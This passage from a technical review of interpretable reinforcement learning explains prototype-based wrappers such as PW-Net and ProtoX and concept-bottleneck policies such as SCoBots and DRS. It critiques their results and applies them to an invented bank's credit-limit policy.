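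There is no agreed size at which a tree becomes unreadable. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability has no clear definition or standard measure, and finds that no one type of model best balances readability and performance across tasks. A few dozen leaves, as in many SYMPOL trees, seems manageable for a validator to read in an afternoon, but several hundred is probably too many.

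Published diagrams can make trees look simpler than they are. Qian and colleagues cut their trees to a depth of three for display, but they report the fidelity and reward of the full trees. If a bank did this, its validators would see a diagram of the shortened tree alongside test results for the full one.

How easy a tree is to read depends as much on its inputs as on its size. Ringer and Tokic count leaves but acknowledge that a larger tree with understandable inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one. In the Atari games, Qian and colleagues' trees test 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. One path checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then feature 7 at most 1.97, then feature 11 at most 20.08. Even this path of three tests is hard to understand, because nobody knows what the features mean.

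## Explaining a policy by comparison with prototype cases

Several methods explain a policy's action by showing which prototypes, or example states, the current state resembles. A credit officer can easily picture a past customer whose limit the policy raised, but a test on "feature 13" would mean nothing to them. The idea comes from image classifiers. A classifier might label a photograph a red-bellied woodpecker because one part resembles a stored picture of a red head and another resembles a stored picture of striped wings. Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022) brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *ProtoX*. They argue that decision trees make sense to people only when the inputs do, whereas prototypes also suit images and text.

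### How a Prototype-Wrapper Network works

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, build the comparison into the policy itself. Their Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net, starts from a policy that somebody has already trained. The policy's encoder f turns the state s into a vector z, often of about a hundred numbers, and a final linear layer turns z into a score for each action:

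z = f(s)

scores = Wz + b

PW-Net keeps the encoder, frozen so that its weights no longer change, and replaces the final layer. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the new calculation:

1. Encode the current state to get z.
2. For each prototype, pass z through a separate linear layer, called a projection, to get a new vector.
3. Measure the distance d between this vector and the prototype's own vector, and convert it to a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)).
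4. For each action, multiply the similarities of its prototypes by their weights and add up the results.

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the match is perfect. With ε = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, a distance of 0 gives a similarity of 9.21, 0.1 gives 4.61, 1 gives 0.69 and 10 gives 0.01, so one close match counts for more than several loose ones.

Kenny and colleagues chose both the prototypes and the weights by hand before training. The code's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)* page, gives the example of a racing car with prototypes for turning left, turning right, accelerating and braking. If the current state is close to the prototypes for turning left and accelerating, the car does both. If one number controls the steering, with −1 for left and +1 for right, the left and right prototypes need weights of opposite sign. This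 is because similarities are never negative.

Engineers train only the projections. They run the original policy, record its actions, and adjust the projections until the wrapped policy's actions match the recorded ones. This distills the policy, as one would into a tree, but the copy keeps the original's encoder.

PW-Net does not match the original network exactly. In Borzillo and colleagues' tests on the Atari game Pong, it chose the same move about 89 per cent of the time and won by an average of 10.7 points, compared with 11.9 for the original. In a simulated car race, the two earned almost identical rewards, 218.6 and 218.4.

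Kenny and colleagues call PW-Net interpretable by design, while a later paper that builds on it calls it post-hoc. As with a tree, the right label depends on whether the invented bank uses the wrapper to make decisions. If the bank kept the original network for decisions and used the wrapper only for explanations, 89 per cent agreement between the two would mean that 22,000 of 200,000 accounts got an explanation for an action the original network did not choose.

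### Past customers as prototypes

Suppose the invented bank wraps its credit-limit policy and picks four past customers as prototypes, each with a weight of 1. A new account uses 40 per cent of its limit and has no missed payments:

| Past customer | Credit use | Missed payments | Action | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 35% | 0 | Raise | 0.1 | 4.61 |
| Ben | 60% | 0 | Raise | 0.5 | 1.61 |
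| Carla | 85% | 0 | Hold | 1 | 0.69 |
| Dev | 95% | 3 | Cut | 3 | 0.11 |

The policy raises the credit limit because that action scores about 6.2, compared with 0.69 for holding it and 0.11 for cutting it. The explanation is that the account closely resembles Ana's and, to a lesser extent, Ben's. A credit officer can look up both records and disagree.

The action with the nearest prototype doesn't always get the highest score. If Ana and Ben were both at a distance of 0.5 and Carla at 0.25, raising would score 3.22 and holding 2.83, although Carla is the closest match. Raising would score higher only because it has two prototypes. To prevent this, the bank would need to give each action the same number of prototypes or reduce the weights of actions that have more.

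The scores 6.2 and 0.69 only rank the actions, whereas the invented value function's 120 for raising and 100 for holding were forecasts of profit that the bank could later check. PW-Net explains the choice of action but not the profit forecast.

A credit officer may also read more into Ana's record than it contains. Ana is there because the policy raises limits on accounts like hers, which doesn't mean the raise went well. If she defaulted a year later, she would still be an accurate example of what the policy does. The bank should therefore show each prototype's later history beside it. (Researchers also use prototypes to estimate a new policy's value from past records, where the outcomes matter more than the resemblance.)

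### Imitating a policy from recordings

PW-Net needs access to the original network's encoder, whereas ProtoX needs only recorded states and actions. A bank could therefore apply ProtoX to a policy bought from a vendor that keeps the network secret.

Ragodos and colleagues train a new encoder on the recordings. It learns to place two states close together if they occurred at nearly the same time and the agent took the same action in both. It learns to separate two states if the agent took different actions in them, even moments apart, or if they come from distant parts of the game. The trained encoder mostly groups states that look alike.

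A policy often has to treat states alike that look different. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a green pipe looks nothing like a hole in the ground, but Mario has to jump over both. Ragodos and colleagues call this scenario similarity. To capture it, they freeze the encoder and add a linear layer A, which training can adjust to bring the pipe and the hole closer together. A penalty limits how far the layer can rearrange everything else:

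‖AᵀA − I‖²

When AᵀA equals the identity matrix I, the layer preserves every distance and the penalty is zero. In the paper's example, without this layer, the 30 states closest to a picture of Mario jumping a hole all showed him jumping a hole. With the layer, the closest 30 also included states showing the pipe.

ProtoX then converts each distance d into a similarity of exp(−0.05d) and adds up the similarities using learned weights. Each prototype has a weight for each action, and the weight can be negative, so resembling Carla could count against a raise as well as for holding. In one frame where Mario stood in front of a pipe, running right and jumping had the highest score, 27.8. The contributing prototypes included a pipe, a hole and a brick to hit from below.

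For the bank, such a pair might be an account at 90 per cent of its limit and an account with a default probability of 8 per cent. Ragodos and colleagues argue that pairs like this are useful because they make people ask what the two states have in common. A credit officer would probably answer that both customers are risky, but ProtoX could pair them because the policy refused both, even if it did so for unrelated reasons.

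Ragodos and colleagues aim for fidelity rather than good play, and they report that ProtoX achieves high fidelity. However, ProtoX measures similarity with its own encoder, which they trained partly to match how similar states look to people, so it can reproduce the original policy's actions while relying on quite different features. PW-Net has an advantage here because its comparisons at least start from the numbers the original network calculates.

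### Learning the prototypes during training

Choosing prototypes by hand takes expertise, and in some tasks nobody would know what to choose. Borzillo and colleagues' Shared-PW-Net learns them instead. It has a pool of trainable prototypes and a fixed number of slots for each action, and training fills each slot with one prototype from the pool. Actions can share a prototype. For example, an account that has just reached 80 per cent credit use might be informative about both raising and holding.

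For each action, Borzillo and colleagues cluster the states in which the original network performed that action strongly and use the cluster centres as the initial prototypes. Training then moves the prototypes, which may leave them at points that correspond to no real state. To give people real examples to look at, the method replaces each prototype with the nearest real example every two passes through the data, starting from the tenth pass.

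Shared-PW-Net earned 219.4 in the car race and 13.0 in Pong, slightly above the original network on both. A simpler version that also learned its prototypes and weights earned only 112 in the race. Regularly replacing its prototypes with real examples did not change that score, so the improvement must come from the shared pool, the starting points or some other part of the design.

In the race, Shared-PW-Net's actions differed from the original network's by a mean squared error of 0.44, compared with 0.06 for PW-Net with hand-picked prototypes. The two wrappers earned nearly the same reward, so a validator who looked only at reward would miss that the hand-picked version copied the original network more closely.

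### Choosing the prototypes automatically

In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) choose prototypes separately from training the wrapper. They run the trained policy, record the encoded state and action at each step, and train a small one-layer network to map each encoded state to 50 numbers. The mapping should put states with the same action close together, keep states with different actions apart, and preserve the local shape of the data. The method assumes that encoded states lie on a curved surface that is nearly flat up close, and it fits small flat patches to groups of neighbouring states. It then treats two states on the same patch as more alike than two equally distant states on different patches.

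Each action also has a proxy, a vector that starts at random and moves during training to represent the action's states. After training, the recorded state nearest to the proxy becomes the action's prototype, and PW-Net uses it as it would a hand-picked one. The paper's formula for grouping the states appears to have its signs reversed, because minimising it would push an action's states away from their own proxy. A bank would need to check the published code before relying on the method.

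Vamshi and Yang decide against using the average state for each action because outliers distort it and it can fall between groups of states. Suppose the bank raises limits for one group of customers who use 10 per cent of their credit and another group who use 60 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, which may not describe any customer. However, Vamshi and Yang keep only one prototype per action in their main experiments, so the prototype would come from one group and the other would have no example.

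They tested the method on six tasks. These are the average rewards on three of them:

| Method | Car Racing | Two-legged walking | Spacecraft landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 219.6 | 312.3 | 214.8 |
| PW-Net, automatic prototypes | 220.9 | 312.1 | 218.0 |
| PW-Net, earlier choice of prototypes | 220.7 | 308.3 | 216.4 |
| Prototypes learned jointly with the task | −10.2 | 197.9 | 131.0 |
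| Cluster centres (k-means) | −1.6 | −105.7 | −423.4 |
| VIPER tree | – | −92.4 | −423.2 |

PW-Net scores about as well as the original network on all three tasks with automatic prototypes. With the earlier choice of prototypes, it does so on two and scores about 1 per cent lower on walking. The large gap between PW-Net and the other methods depends on how well those methods were implemented. Borzillo and colleagues' version with jointly learned prototypes scored 112 in Car Racing rather than −10. Marton and colleagues' copied trees averaged −150 on spacecraft landing, which is poor but far better than −423. Vamshi and Yang also took PW-Net's scores for Car Racing and Pong from the 2023 paper, so they did not compare the two under identical conditions on those tasks.

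The argument against averages is also weaker than it first appears. For two tasks without hand-picked prototypes, Vamshi and Yang report using the average state for each action as PW-Net's prototype. On one of these tasks, swinging up a jointed arm, PW-Net scored −84.7 with the averages and −83.1 with automatically chosen prototypes, while the original network scored −85.5. These differences are smaller than their margins of error. If a crude average does as well as a carefully selected case, a high reward is little evidence that the selected case is a good example.

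As prototypes were added, rewards for walking rose and then levelled off, while rewards in Pong rose and then fell. Vamshi and Yang suggest that encoding Pong's pixels introduces noise, which builds up as the number of prototypes increases.

Their treatment of continuous actions is harder to defend for a bank. The selection needs each state to belong to one action, so when the policy outputs several numbers, the method labels the state by the one largest in magnitude and ignores its sign. In the walking task, a strong push forwards and a strong push backwards at the same joint therefore count as the same action. If the bank's policy output a percentage change in the limit, a raise of 20 per cent and a cut of 20 per cent would share one prototype. They avoid this problem in Car Racing by first splitting steering into left and right.

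*This State Looks Like That*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, avoids this by giving each prototype a bell-shaped distribution over actions. Each prototype represents a cluster of states, and the agent, ProtoSAC, mixes the distributions in proportion to each prototype's similarity to the current state. Suppose an account has a similarity share of 0.75 with a prototype customer whose typical change is +12 per cent and 0.25 with one whose typical change is −4 per cent. The average change is then 0.75 × 12 − 0.25 × 4 = 8 per cent. ProtoSAC learns its prototypes and policy together from the start, without copying an earlier network, and it matched the ordinary version of its training algorithm on eight control tasks. This is better than earlier attempts to learn prototypes jointly might have suggested, and a bank without an existing network might not need to train a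 black box first.

### Whether prototypes help people predict failures

Kenny and colleagues also tested PW-Net with people. Participants who were given its explanations were better at judging when to trust the agent, and did better at the task, than those given standard explanations or a black box. Vamshi and Yang say the hand-picked prototypes help people predict both successes and failures.

Vamshi and Yang tested whether automatically chosen prototypes have the same benefit by showing 20 scenes from Car Racing to each of two groups of 25 people. In ten scenes, the car drove safely on the ordinary track. In the other ten, it failed on a modified track with new types of road and red obstacles. One group saw the prototypes, while the other read only that the car had learned "from millions of simulations" and that no explanation was available. Everyone then rated on a five-point scale whether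 the car would drive safely.

On the ordinary track, the two groups gave similar ratings. On the modified track, the group with prototypes rated the car's safety more accurately, while the other group tended to overestimate it. This kind of benefit matters for a bank because reviewers most need help with the cases that a policy gets wrong.

The study's results have a simpler explanation, however. Every unfamiliar scene ended in failure and every familiar one in safe driving, so participants could do well by distrusting anything that looked new. Pictures of the ordinary track make a red obstacle stand out whether or not the network uses those pictures to steer. Showing another group random pictures from the same track would have tested this. The sentence about millions of simulations may also have made the control group more trusting.

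Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action. They rated the automatic and hand-picked prototypes about equally for accelerating, but slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions.

Further evidence from image classifiers suggests that people benefit from seeing several examples. In a user study in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw several images for each prototype scored 62.1 per cent, while people who saw only one scored 51.5 per cent, which was not reliably better than guessing. With one image, a person can't tell whether the bird's colour, its pose or the branch behind it matters. Several customers like Ana would similarly help a credit officer see what they share, but Vamshi and Yang provide only one prototype per action.

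### Similar in what respect?

The main claim for PW-Net is that its explanation always matches its decision, because it computes the action from the similarities to the prototypes. This is true of the wrapped policy and is a real advantage over a heat map or a surrogate. But the distances come from an encoder that nobody can interpret, so two inputs may be close together for reasons nobody can identify.

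The invented network from earlier looks only at credit use and ignores missed payments, so its encoder need not keep any information about them. Suppose the bank wraps this network, and a new customer, Eve, uses 35 per cent of her limit and has missed two payments. Eve's encoded account is the same as Ana's, so the distance is 0 and the similarity is 9.21. The credit officer reads that Eve resembles Ana, looks up Ana's record and sees that she always pays on time. The officer then falsely concludes that the policy rewards reliable payers, even though every number in the explanation is correct.

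The bank could catch this by editing Eve's record. Changing her missed payments from two to none leaves the distance to Ana at 0, but raising her credit use to 85 per cent increases it. This is feature attribution applied to a distance instead of a decision. It works, but it brings back the problem of related inputs, and it means the prototypes can't replace attribution.

A comparison can also become circular. Suppose the encoder and the projections map every account whose limit the policy would raise to the same point. Any of those customers could then equally well be the prototype, and "similar to Ana" would mean only "gets the same action as Ana". Training pushes PW-Net in this direction because it adjusts the projections solely to reproduce the original policy's actions. A validator could replace Ana with a randomly chosen customer whose limit the policy raised, retrain the projections,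 and check whether the decisions change. If they don't, Ana's particular circumstances don't explain them.

The projections also add many parameters. One of the Advanzia Bank networks has layers of 128 units. If each projection reduced those 128 values to 50, it would need 128 × 50 + 50 = 6,450 parameters, and ten actions with one prototype each would need 64,500. The network being explained has a little over 17,000. Each projection is a simple linear layer, but a wrapper nearly four times the size of the original network fits poorly with the goal of making the model easier to inspect.

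An encoder is most justified for images, because comparing two screens pixel by pixel is useless. A bank with five meaningful inputs could compare accounts on those inputs directly. It might define distance as the difference in credit use plus twice the difference in default probability, each on a standard scale, and share that rule with its staff. Anyone could then work out why Eve is close to Ana. A policy that uses this distance might earn less than the network, but the bank should measure that loss before accepting an opaque definition of similarity.

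### Repeated prototypes and unfamiliar accounts

Learned prototypes are often poor examples. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) asked 15 people to judge the prototypes of two image classifiers. They found only 27 per cent of one classifier's prototypes and 20 per cent of the other's fully useful for identifying the right class. The paper also notes many repeated prototypes among closely related classes, such as species of bird.

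Near-duplicate prototypes can change a policy's decisions as well as waste a reader's time. If the bank added a prototype customer almost identical to Ana, a new account at a distance of 0.1 from both would get 9.2 points towards a raise instead of 4.6. Shared-PW-Net's training penalises an action for filling two slots with the same prototype, but the action can still use two different prototypes that are nearly the same. A bank could measure the distances between prototypes and merge any that are very close.

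Accounts that resemble no prototype are a greater danger. If the nearest customers for raising, holding and cutting the limit are at distances of 10, 11 and 12, their similarities are 0.0099, 0.0082 and 0.0069. PW-Net still raises the limit because that action has the largest similarity, although the account is unlike any of the examples. The bank could send an account to a credit officer whenever no similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.69, which corresponds to a distance of 1. Each prototype would need its own threshold, because each has its own projection and therefore its own scale.

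This safeguard works only if the encoder places unusual accounts far from the prototypes. The encoder that ignores missed payments would place a customer with ten of them close to Ana. Vamshi and Yang's modified race track would be a good test of the safeguard because the car failed there, but they do not report how far those scenes were from the prototypes.

### Using real customers as examples

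Vamshi and Yang, like Borzillo and colleagues, use real recorded states as prototypes because people can inspect them. This raises no privacy concern in a racing game, but at a bank, Ana's financial history becomes part of a model and appears in front of credit officers, validators and perhaps examiners, long after she has closed her account. Removing her name may not be enough, because a colleague or neighbour who works at the bank could recognise her from an unusual combination of income, borrowing and missed payments.

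If Ana then asks the bank to delete her data, and privacy law gives her that right, the bank would have to choose another prototype, retrain the projections and validate the policy again. It could reduce the risk by blurring her figures slightly, or by inventing a typical customer and running that record through the encoder. An invented customer protects Ana's privacy, but the bank would need to check that the combination of figures is plausible, as it would when filling in missing inputs for Shapley values.

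In a refusal letter, the bank can't tell Eve that it refused her a higher limit because she resembles Carla, since a resemblance to another customer isn't a specific reason. PW-Net's distances don't show in readable form which factors the bank considered. Its successor, CW-Net, compares states with named concepts instead of prototypes.

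## Policies that decide through named concepts

Unlike a resemblance to Carla, a lost job is a reason that a refusal letter can give. A concept-bottleneck policy decides entirely through named properties of this kind. One model, the concept predictor g, works out the concepts from the state. A second model, the action selector f, sees only the concepts and chooses the action:

π(s) = f(g(s))

Researchers first used this design for image classifiers, which might predict the colour of a bird's wings before naming its species. It helps most when the raw input is hard to read. The five inputs of the Advanzia policies already have names, so suppose instead that the invented bank gives its policy two years of transactions from each account. The concept predictor turns them into two probabilities: J, that the customer has lost their job, and B, that they have recently borrowed elsewhere. The action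 selector raises the limit if this score is above zero and otherwise holds it:

20 − 30J − 15B

For an account with J = 0.9 and B = 0.1, the score is −8.5 and the policy holds the limit. A credit officer sees the 90 per cent chance of job loss, phones the customer and learns that their salary now goes to another bank. The officer sets J to 0, the score rises to 18.5, and the policy raises the limit. Researchers call this correction an intervention. Validators can also intervene, changing one concept at a time to see how the policy responds.

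Engineers often train the two models together by minimising a combined loss:

L = L_RL + λL_C

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, L_C penalises wrong concept predictions, and λ sets the balance between them. To calculate L_C, somebody has to supply the correct concepts for every state the agent visits in training, which may be millions.

### Training with fewer labels

*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of concept labels needed by choosing which states to label. They train the concept predictor on a small labelled batch, freeze it, and train the action selector by ordinary reinforcement learning. Then they collect new states from the improved policy and repeat, because a better policy reaches states that an early policy never reaches. They keep only a random fraction of these states, since consecutive frames are nearly identical. They then train several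 concept predictors and request labels for the kept states on which the predictions disagree most. If three of five models predict that a door is open and two that it is closed, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

With these labels, LICORICE earned nearly the maximum reward on all five tasks, as did an earlier method that labelled every state:

| Task | Labels, LICORICE | Labels, earlier method | LICORICE's share of maximum reward with GPT-4o labels |
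|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 4 million | Under 25% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 300 | 4 million | 83% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 300 | 1 million | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | Under 25% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | Under 25% |

The labels in the first column stand in for human ones, but they came from the games' own code and memory and contained almost no errors. The last column shows the results when GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images, did the labelling. It got about 30 per cent of the labels wrong in the door task and over 80 per cent in Boxing and Pong. Newer models would probably do better.

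If a bank employee needed five minutes to judge whether a customer had lost their job, 5,000 labels would take about ten weeks and 10 million would take several centuries. Employees would also disagree about some customers. The experiments did not include this kind of error because their labels came from the games' code.

### An agent that followed the wrong paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, which use concepts that describe relations between objects. SCoBots start with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER copies the network into a decision tree. On nine Atari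 games, SCoBots scored at least about as well as ordinary deep agents, though on some games they had help from concepts and extra rewards that the researchers chose.

Reading the tree revealed a fault in the Pong agent, which based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so its paddle's height is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

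To confirm this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and the ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the deep agents had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a sensible player. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained, and the new agent could play with the opponent visible or invisible.

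Something similar could happen at the invented bank if its marketing department sent offers only to customers it considered safe, and the policy learned to raise limits for people who had received an offer. The policy would do well until the department changed its mailing list. In a concept-based policy, "received an offer" would appear by name in the tree, and the bank could remove it.

SCoBots had unusually good information because Delfosse and colleagues read the objects' positions from the game's memory. When they added position errors and made 5 per cent of detections fail, versions with a neural action selector did noticeably worse in only one game. The choice of concepts mattered more for the versions with decision trees, which did worse on six of the nine games without the relations, because a decision tree can't easily calculate a distance from two positions.

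### Which concepts a policy needs

Delfosse and colleagues chose by hand which concepts to remove, while Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a theory of which ones to keep. The theory starts from the fact that a policy has to treat two states alike if all their concepts have the same values. Treating them alike does little harm if each action has nearly the same value in both states.

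In their small example, an agent moves around a ring of four positions and earns 1 for each step it spends on position 1 or 3. If its only concept is whether the position is even, it earns 9.5 on average, the best possible. If its only concept is whether the position is a multiple of 3, then positions 1, 2 and 4 look identical. Because the agent needs to leave positions 2 and 4, it can't stay at 1 either, and it earns 9.1.

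To measure how different two states are, Raman and colleagues take the largest gap between their action values:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε is the largest such gap between any two states with the same concepts. Using a 2016 theorem about merging states, they show that the best policy restricted to these concepts loses at most this much compared with the best policy of all:

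V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

Suppose two of the invented bank's accounts have the same concepts. Raising is worth 120 on one and 110 on the other, while holding is worth 100 and 95. The gaps are 10 and 5, so ε is 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the loss from merging them is 2 × 10/0.1² = 2,000, although the accounts are worth only about 100 each. The actual loss is zero, because raising is the better choice for both.

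The bound is so large because it allows for the error growing twice. Merging states can distort the estimated values by up to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. A policy that acts on the distorted values could lose up to twice that at each of roughly ten steps. Even in the ring, where the figures match a discount factor of 0.9, the poorer concept has an ε of 1.9 and a bound of 380, but the largest actual loss from any position is 0.9.

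The bank would need an ε below 0.1 to guarantee a loss smaller than 20, which was the advantage of raising in the original example. The bound is therefore useless as a limit in a validation report, though the bank could still use ε to compare sets of concepts.

The theory is also stricter than necessary for good decisions. If raising is worth 1,200 and holding 1,000 on a business account, and they are worth 120 and 100 on a personal account, the values of the two accounts differ by up to 1,080. Merging the accounts would ruin a profit forecast, but the policy would still choose correctly for both because raising is the better action on each.

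### Selecting concepts automatically

Raman and colleagues' algorithm, decision-relevant selection (DRS), takes a list of candidate concepts and a policy already trained without them. It runs the policy to estimate action values, then looks for at most k concepts that leave the smallest total gap in these values between merged pairs of states. The chosen concepts must also separate a set share, normally 75 per cent, of the pairs of states in which the policy takes different actions.

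Another rule in the full version prevents it from counting a pair as separated while a pair with a larger gap remains merged. Suppose the bank may choose only one concept. "Missed a payment" would separate one pair of accounts with a gap of 30, while "uses over half the limit" would separate three other pairs with gaps of 12. The rule forces DRS to choose missed payments, which leaves an ε of 12. Without the rule, DRS would choose credit use, because the three gaps of 12 total 36, which is more than 30, and ε would be 30.

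The proof that DRS finds the smallest possible ε depends on using this rule and dropping the 75 per cent requirement. In their experiments, Raman and colleagues kept the requirement and dropped the rule, which they found too strict in practice, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested. The guarantee also assumes accurate action values. If these are wrong by up to δ, ε can be up to 4δ larger than necessary. An error of 5 in the invented bank's values could add 20 to ε and 4,000 to the bound.

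Wrong concept predictions are a more serious problem. Raman and colleagues prove that no choice of concepts is safe if an adversary can decide where the errors fall. Even if each concept predictor is wrong about just one of the bank's 200,000 accounts, the errors could all fall on the same account and make it look identical to the account it differs from most, which would make ε as large as possible. This result concerns the worst pair of accounts, and one misread account would hardly affect the bank's total profit. But some customers have a reason to cause errors. For example, someone who has lost their job could move money between their own accounts each month so that it looks like a salary.

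DRS-log, a variant for predictors with random, independent errors, favours sets in which several concepts distinguish the same states. If a concept differs between two states and its predictor is right with probability p, the two predictions still differ with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.905 at 95 per cent accuracy. With two such concepts, the probability that at least one still distinguishes the states is 1 − 0.095² = 0.991. A bank's errors may not be independent, since one missing month of transactions could distort several concepts at once.

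### How well the selected concepts worked

Raman and colleagues tested DRS on pole balancing, the door task, Pong, Boxing and a simulator of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. They used it to select a quarter of the candidate concepts and compared it with random selection and two simple rules. With perfect concept predictions, DRS beat the best alternative by 159 per cent on pole balancing, 44 per cent on insulin, 28 per cent on the door task and 5 per cent on Boxing, but it did poorly on Pong. With learned predictors, which they tested on every task except insulin, DRS and DRS-log were the best or close to it on each task. Selection took under ten minutes, even with 228 candidates in Pong.

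Choosing concepts well could not make up for having too few of them or predicting them inaccurately. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores on pole balancing never exceeded 38 with two concepts, or 43 with predictors that were 85 per cent accurate. They reached 77 with three concepts predicted at 95 per cent accuracy.

The researchers also weakened the policies and concept predictors, then simulated a person correcting a random half of the concepts. DRS's policies still earned the most reward, by margins of 87 per cent on the door task and 40 per cent on pole balancing, but only 4 per cent on Pong and 0.5 per cent on Boxing. Part of this lead existed before the corrections. On pole balancing, correcting half the concepts raised DRS's reward by just 7 per cent.

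They also prove that better-chosen concepts keep their advantage at every level of correction, assuming that a set of concepts that does better with accurate predictions also does better with inaccurate ones. The Pong results are hard to reconcile with this assumption, since DRS did poorly there with perfect concepts and well with imperfect ones.

### Concepts that nobody named

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, finds concepts by clustering and doesn't use human names. The method, PRISM, sorts the outputs of a trained agent's encoder into 64 clusters, then trains a new policy that receives only the current cluster's number. Pravetz mainly aims to transfer strategies between agents, but also tests what the clusters do.

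The agents played Go on a 7×7 board against GnuGo, a standard program. In 500 positions, Pravetz replaced the cluster number with each of five alternatives, and the chosen move changed in 69.4 per cent of the 2,500 trials. This shows that the clusters cause the moves, but the design almost guarantees this result because the policy has no other information about the board. The test doesn't show that a cluster corresponds to anything a Go player would recognise.

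Pravetz then disabled one cluster at a time by playing random legal moves whenever it was active:

| Cluster | Share of positions | Win rate when disabled |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |

C16 mattered about eleven times as much as C47, the most common cluster, relative to how often each was active. A bank that judged its concepts by how often they occur could make a costly mistake, because a concept such as "two missed payments" might cover 2 per cent of accounts but much of the losses.

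However, win rates against GnuGo are a rough measure. Another agent's policy won 98 per cent of its games even though its encoder put every position in the same cluster, so it always made the same choice. The clusters also changed considerably when Pravetz repeated the clustering with a different random start. In Breakout, the method failed, and the reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3. The right move depends on where the ball is heading, which the clusters didn't capture.

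*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also lets training discover the concepts, but for teams of agents in games such as *StarCraft*. Each agent calculates its action values from a small set of concepts, and the researchers work out afterwards what each concept represents. In one run, Concept 9 was associated with a particular enemy unit. Training also rewards concepts from which a decoder can reconstruct everything the agent observed. This helps tie the concepts to the game, but it also encourages each one to carry extra detail, which most work on named concepts tries to prevent.

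### Information that leaks through a concept

A unit trained to predict a named concept can also encode other information, which Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) call information leakage in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They point out that the usual loss only requires each unit to predict its concept, so a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

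Suppose the invented bank's J is about 0.95 for customers who have lost their job and use most of their credit, and about 0.85 for those who have lost their job but use little. Both scores correctly indicate job loss. If the action selector cuts the credit limit only when J is above 0.9, its decision also depends on credit use, which no concept represents. A letter that gives job loss as the only reason would be incomplete. Interventions also become unreliable. If an officer confirms that a light user of credit has lost their job and sets J to 1, the policy cuts the limit, even though J already correctly indicated job loss.

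Almudévar and colleagues tested this on images of simple objects, using a set of concepts that omitted a factor that helps to identify an object's shape. A standard concept bottleneck still identified the shape 99.9 per cent of the time. When they forced each unit to carry almost no information beyond its own concept, accuracy fell to 24.9 per cent, so most of the original performance had come from leaked information. The drop was smaller on photographs, from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent for bird species and from 91.1 to 88.7 per cent for animals.

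*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests for leakage. One shuffles the concept labels, which should reduce a model to guessing if it relies on what the concepts mean. The other gives the model the true value of every concept, which should never make it less accurate. A type of bottleneck that needs no human labels failed both tests, staying almost as accurate with shuffled labels and becoming much less accurate with the true concepts.

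### Repairs, and a defence of leakage

The simplest fix is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second model. In the credit example, 0.85 and 0.95 would both become 1, removing the hidden information about credit use. Models that round their concepts stayed at or near chance in the shuffling test. Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty, since a 51 per cent chance of job loss would count the same as a 99 per cent chance.

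Almudévar and colleagues instead add a term to the loss that penalises a unit for carrying any information beyond its concept. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use a similar penalty and report that it can improve accuracy, for example from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent for a standard bottleneck on bird photographs. The two results are compatible, since a light penalty may remove mostly noise, while a heavy one removes information that the model was using. Almudévar and colleagues also saw a slight gain on birds at their lightest setting. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) splits one large decision into a series of smaller ones that each use only a few concepts, which leaves less room for information to leak at any one step.

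*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because a list of concepts is rarely complete. Given only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a model with little leakage was right 47.6 per cent of the time, while a model with the same concepts and 500 unlabelled units was right 73.3 per cent of the time. The second model was trained with an extra penalty for wrong answers after every concept had been set to its true value, and it responded well to corrections. The two models relied on similar concepts, sharing an average of 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species.

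This is a good argument for an adviser that a person can correct, but a weak one for refusal letters. The extra 26 percentage points came from information outside the named concepts, and a bank has to state the principal factors it actually considered. If the 500 units encoded a customer's age, nobody reading the concepts would know. The bank could still train both versions and use the gap between them as a sign of how much its list of concepts leaves out. If the gap is large, it could look for the missing concepts and add them.

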